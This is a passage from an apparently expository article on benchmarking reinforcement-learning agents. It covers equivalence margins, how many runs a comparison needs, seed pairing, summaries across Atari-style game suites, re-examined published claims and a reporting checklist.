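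Researchers have to fix the margin before they see the results, since a slightly wider one can change the conclusion. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared ten pairs of language models. Five pairs passed with a margin of 0.02 in the models' prediction error, and all ten passed with 0.03.

Whether two agents match also depends on the scale used to measure their scores. If scores are measured against the 2013 expert, who scored 28,010 at Seaquest, a margin of five percentage points is about 1,400 game points. The 90% interval is well within that margin, so the linear agent and DQN would count as matched. But random play scores only about 1,300 points less than the linear agent, so it would also be within the margin. The margin therefore has to be much smaller than the difference between a trained agent's score and a random one's.

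*Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) compared linear and multi-layer probes, small models that read information from inside a larger network, and set its margin at twice a tolerance measured in the data. A margin can also be based on how much performance a user would give up for an agent that trains on an ordinary processor. If the only question is whether the classical agent is good enough, it is sufficient to test whether it is worse by more than the margin, because it doesn't matter if it is much better.

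### How many runs a match takes

Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, give a formula for the number of runs. For two agents with standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and a margin m, each agent needs about

n = (s₁² + s₂²) × (1.645 + 1.282)² ÷ m²

runs. The 1.645 comes from the 5% error rate. The 1.282 gives the study an 80% chance of confirming a match if the agents really are equal. Applied to Seaquest, the formula gives:

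| Margin, as a share of DQN's score | Points | Runs per agent |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 74 | about 1,000 |
| 10% | 149 | about 250 |
| 25% | 371 | 40 |
| 50% | 743 | 10 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of runs needed. A DQN run took about a week on a graphics chip in 2015, so 250 runs on one chip would have taken nearly five years for one game. Extra runs of the linear agent, which needs less compute, would hardly help, because DQN would still need more than 200 runs even if the linear agent's average were known exactly.

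These figures assume that the two agents are equal. If DQN's true lead is 83 points, as observed, confirming a match within 149 points would take about 900 runs per agent, and showing that the lead is real would take about 740. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, explain how to do the second calculation for deep agents. *What Broke & Why* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to reinforcement learning on language models, where runs varied by about 5 percentage points. Detecting a gain of 5 points required 16 runs per side, and detecting a gain of 2 points required 99.

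The formula also needs the standard deviations, which the researcher has to estimate from earlier runs. Five runs give only a rough estimate of DQN's, so the number of runs needed for Seaquest, estimated at 250, could be anywhere from about 110 to 1,800. Knopov and Shvai had the same problem when they re-examined an earlier study by Knopov of two ways to train an image model. The study used two runs per method and failed to confirm a match. Given how much the runs varied, it had only about a 3% chance of confirming one even if the methods were identical. The best estimate of the number needed was 12 runs per method, but the plausible range was 4 to 3,542. Knopov and Shvai suggest running a small pilot study, then calculating the number of runs from a cautiously high estimate of the standard deviation.

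### More games or more runs

A trained agent scores differently from game to game, and a newly trained copy will have a different average. Playing more test games reduces only the first kind of variation. Suppose the averages of different DQN runs have a standard deviation of 700 points, and the scores of any one trained agent have a standard deviation of 500. If each run's score is an average over 100 games, the scores of different runs have a standard deviation of

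√(700² + 500² ÷ 100) ≈ 702

and playing 10,000 games per run would lower it only to 700.

DQN's 2015 results came from one training run per game. One run gives no estimate of the spread between runs, so these results can't show how well DQN would do if trained again. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls a result from one seed an anecdote. If DQN's Seaquest scores follow a bell curve with the standard deviation found in 2018, two runs of the same agent will differ by more than 700 points about half the time.

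A few runs can also agree by luck. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, by Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), gives an example from PuddleWorld, a small navigation task in which about 5% of DQN runs do very badly. 60% of the time, a set of ten runs will include none of these failures, and the researcher will then overestimate DQN's average performance and underestimate its spread. About 30 runs were enough to estimate the average there.

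*CRAX* (2026) found something similar on simulated control tasks with safety limits. The typical 95% interval was ±90% of the average score after two runs, ±40% after three and ±22% after five. But on two tasks the interval was narrower after three runs than after 20, because the first three runs happened to have similar scores.

### Averages, reliability and shared luck

Two agents can have the same average score but differ in reliability. On Seaquest, DQN's runs varied more than twice as much as the linear agent's. Even if more runs showed that the averages were equal, someone who could train only once might prefer the linear agent. To measure reliability, Patterson and colleagues recommend tolerance intervals, which estimate the range that contains, say, 90% of all runs. As runs accumulate, a tolerance interval settles at the agent's real spread, whereas the width of a confidence interval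 for the average shrinks towards zero.

They also recommend pairing the runs. Each pair has one run of each agent, both using the same random numbers for the game, and the analysis uses the difference between the two results. If both agents start in a bad position, the bad luck partly cancels out. The game and the agent need separate random number generators, because a network uses many random numbers to set its starting weights, while a linear agent whose weights start at zero uses none. With a shared generator, the two agents would start the game in different positions.

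*Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) is a good example to follow. It compares variants of Q-learning and DQN on 50 paired seeds and gives intervals for both the differences and the success rates. Even when all 50 runs succeed, the 95% interval for the true success rate extends down to 92.9%. Pairing probably helps less on Atari, because two agents that move differently soon face different situations, where the same random number no longer affects them in the same way.

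Patterson and colleagues tested their advice by repeating a 2018 comparison in which SAC beat DDPG, an older deep agent, on HalfCheetah. The original had five runs per agent. With 30, SAC's average was lower than published and its runs varied more. The published code included examples that began with 10,000 random actions, which the paper did not mention. Adding these actions restored SAC's average but not its narrow spread. The closest reproduction came from keeping the best five of the 30 seeds. This shows how good an agent can look on five favourable seeds, but it does not prove that the original team selected its seeds.

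The comparison had also understated the performance of the older agent, DDPG. With better settings and without the random start for either agent, DDPG was at least competitive with SAC. Patterson and colleagues also list failing to test much simpler agents, or even random play, as a common error.

### Summarising many games

A suite of 60 games needs some kind of summary, and the choice can decide the winner. Here are invented human-normalised scores for two agents on four games, with two runs per game:

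| Game | Linear agent | Deep agent |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10%, 20% | 0%, 0% |
| B | 50%, 60% | 30%, 80% |
| C | 70%, 80% | 55%, 75% |
| D | 90%, 100% | 500%, 700% |

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, discuss the following summaries:

| Summary | How to calculate it | Linear agent | Deep agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | average of all scores | 60% | 180% |
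| Median | middle of the four game averages | 65% | 60% |
| Interquartile mean | average after dropping the top and bottom quarters of all runs | 65% | 60% |
| Optimality gap | average shortfall below 100%, so lower is better | 40% | 45% |
| Probability of improvement | chance of winning on a random game, with one run of each agent | 56% | 44% |

The deep agent's mean is three times the linear agent's, entirely because of game D. The linear agent is slightly ahead on every other summary statistic. The median depends on only a few of the scores, so an agent can score zero on nearly half the games without changing it. Agarwal and colleagues prefer the interquartile mean, which is less sensitive to extreme scores than the mean but still uses the middle half of the runs.

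That resistance is a drawback when comparing classical and deep agents, because in this example the interquartile mean drops every run of games A and D, where the agents differ most. Games with enormous gaps, such as Frostbite and Star Gunner, could disappear from a real comparison in the same way. Patterson and colleagues also advise caution in applying the interquartile mean to the runs of a single game, because it can hide failures. Some of their DQN agents learned to jump off the cliff in Cliff World every time, and dropping those runs would hide a weakness of DQN.

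A performance profile keeps all the scores by plotting the share of runs above each possible threshold. In the example, all eight linear runs score above 0%, compared with six of the deep agent's. No linear runs score above 100%, but two of the deep agent's do. The curves cross, so neither agent is better at every threshold.

Each summary also needs a confidence interval, which a stratified bootstrap can provide. For each game, the computer draws at random twice from the agent's two runs, allowing repeats, and then recalculates the summary. For the deep agent on game B, it may draw 30 and 80, 30 twice, or 80 twice. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. To test for a match, the researcher applies the same procedure to the difference between the agents and checks whether the middle 90% of the results lies inside the margin.

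Showing a match on the average across a suite takes far fewer runs per game than showing one on a single game. If the difference on each of 60 games has a standard error of 20 percentage points, the average difference has a standard error of 20 ÷ √60, or about 2.6 points. But a match shown this way would apply only to the average over those 60 games.

### Published claims, re-examined

Agarwal and colleagues trained five deep agents 100 times on each of the 26 games in the two-hour Atari test, then drew smaller samples from those runs to see what a typical study would have found. The published medians, based on 5 to 20 runs, were often far from the averages over many samples. Establishing a 10% improvement in the median took about 100 runs per game. Even two sets of 100 runs of the same agent could differ by 20%. The interquartile mean needed fewer runs.

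Some rankings reversed. For example, the agent CURL had a higher published median than the retuned Rainbow, but CURL's designers had used maximum scores. When the retuned Rainbow was also scored by its maximums, it was far ahead of CURL's published results, and the full analysis strongly favoured the retuned Rainbow.

Results on 200 million frames were also less certain than they had seemed. The confidence intervals for C51 and a DQN with a newer optimiser overlapped heavily, although researchers had considered C51 substantially better than DQN. On six control tasks, most agents did not consistently rank above the agents they were said to improve on. On Procgen, several claimed improvements had only a 50% to 70% chance of outscoring the earlier method on a random game.

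Overlapping confidence intervals do not show that two agents match. If one agent scores 100 ± 10 and another 115 ± 10, the intervals overlap, but the difference is 15 ± 14, which excludes zero. Agarwal and colleagues therefore recommend calculating an interval for the difference.

### One number or sixty

The linear agent and DQN split the games evenly, which supports the call by Castro, one of Agarwal's co-authors, for reporting results on individual games. Saying that the two agents "match on Atari" would hide how badly each lost some games. A paper should state whether it claims a match on average or on every game.

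If two agents were identical, 60 separate tests at the 5% level would still find about three significant differences. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes corrections for this, the simplest of which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. A claim to match on *every* game needs no such correction, because every test has to succeed. But a study with an 80% chance of confirming a match on each game would have almost no chance of confirming all 60.

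A practical compromise is to choose one suite-wide summary as the main result and also classify each game as a classical win, a deep win, a match or undecided. Readers can then see whether an average match comes from similar play or from large wins on each side that cancel out. Even with many runs, neither result establishes how the methods would compare on games outside the suite.

### Human scores, records and known optima

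Scores from different games need a common scale before they can be averaged. If each score is divided by another agent's score on the same game, the choice of that agent can decide the result. Suppose agent A scores 10 and 20 on two games and agent B scores 20 and 10. Dividing B's scores by A's gives 2 and 0.5, which average 1.25, so B appears 25% better than A. Dividing A's scores by B's also gives an average of 1.25, so A appears 25% better than B.

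The usual human scale avoids this circularity but is based on one professional tester. Patterson and colleagues add that people react more slowly and have to work a physical controller, so an agent may score many times higher than a human partly because it lacks those limits. *Position* cites earlier work in which giving every Atari game equal weight led to misleading claims of superhuman play. *Position* also tried choosing weights so that no agent could come first merely because the weights suited it, but this made the intervals wider.

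Measuring scores as a percentage of the world record shrinks the differences between weaker agents. In a game whose record is 4,400% of the human tester's score, agents at 66% and 185% of the tester's score reach 1.5% and 4.2% of the record. With a margin of five percentage points on the record scale, they would count as a match, although one scores almost three times as much as the other.

The best possible score would be a better reference point, but nobody knows it for most full-length games. Two groups have therefore built control problems backwards from their solutions. Ibrahim, Ouerdane and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning via Stochastic Converse Optimality*, choose the optimal values and the costs, then work out how the system must behave for those values to be correct. Here is a one-dimensional case of their formulas, leaving out the random noise:

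next state = s + a

cost per step = 1.5s² + a²

With a discount factor of 0.5, the best action is a = −s/2 and the total discounted cost from state s is 2s². From s = 10, the agent chooses −5, at an immediate cost of 150 + 25 = 175. The total cost from the next state, 5, is 2 × 25 = 50, or 25 after discounting, so the total is 200, which matches 2 × 10². An agent that jumps straight to zero has a total cost of 150 + 100 = 250, exactly 25% worse than the optimum. Atari scores don't support such an exact comparison with the optimum.

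In *Synthetic Monitoring Environments for Reinforcement Learning*, Pleiss, Schmidt and Schiffer (2026) generate the optimal policy with a random network and reward the agent for choosing nearly the same actions. With one layer the policy is almost linear, and each added layer makes it more irregular. Varying the number of layers would show directly where linear agents fall behind, but Pleiss and colleagues used the method to study three deep agents, PPO, SAC and TD3. The drawback is that the reward depends mainly on copying the right action at each step, so these tasks test how well an agent can represent a policy more than how well it plans ahead.

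### Whether proper benchmarking is affordable

*Position* argues that rigorous benchmarking usually takes too much computing. Its researchers ran eight algorithms about 334,000 times on each of 14 small problems and treated the results as the truth. They then simulated studies of ordinary size. With equal weights, the bootstrap intervals needed somewhere between 50 and 100 runs per problem, or more, to become reliable. Even at 100 runs, they were about 0.15 wide on a scale of roughly 0 to 1. Well-known papers often use one to five runs, so reliable intervals would take at least 20 to 50 times as much computing.

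Agarwal and colleagues are more optimistic than *Position*, having found good intervals with as few as ten runs per game. The two results are compatible because Agarwal and colleagues checked the median and the interquartile mean over 26 games, while *Position* used the mean over fewer problems and required the intervals for all the algorithms to be correct at once. Ten runs per game is therefore a reasonable minimum for an interquartile mean over a large suite, but not for a claim about a single game.

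*Position* recommends spending more effort on controlled experiments that explain why an algorithm works. Patterson and colleagues agree, and add, by analogy, that a laboratory that can afford only one rat should study a different question. For comparing classical and deep agents, this advice favours experiments that change only the features or only the learning rule. A large effect can show up in a few runs, as it did on Beam Rider.

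Such experiments cannot replace a benchmark when the claim is that two agents score equally well. But that claim is practical to test on small problems. At the speeds in the six-task comparison that tile coding won, 250 runs each of a linear and a deep agent would take about four days on one processor.

### A reporting checklist

The checklist below is for a study that compares a classical agent with a deep one. The researchers should decide the first five items before the main runs begin.

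| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Claim | equal final score, equal score for the same experience or equal score for the same computing; on average or on every game |
| Equivalence margin | its size, its scale and the reason for choosing it |
| Number of runs | the spread in the pilot runs, the target chance of confirming a match and the resulting number for each agent |
| Main score | how each run is scored, at which checkpoints and over how many games |
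| Rules and inputs | every game setting, what each agent observes and all software versions |
| Budget | frames, tuning trials, processor hours, hardware and game-specific human work for both sides |
| Simple references | random play, a fixed action and a current strong agent, under the same rules |
| Seeds | new seeds for the final runs, and whether the runs are paired |
| Failed runs | all of them, included in the averages and never replaced |
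| Results for each game | average, standard deviation and number of runs for both agents, with an interval for the difference |
| Results for the suite | a summary chosen in advance with an interval for the difference, plus a performance profile |
| Verdict | match, difference or undecided, by the rule set in advance |
| Data | the score of every run, with the code |
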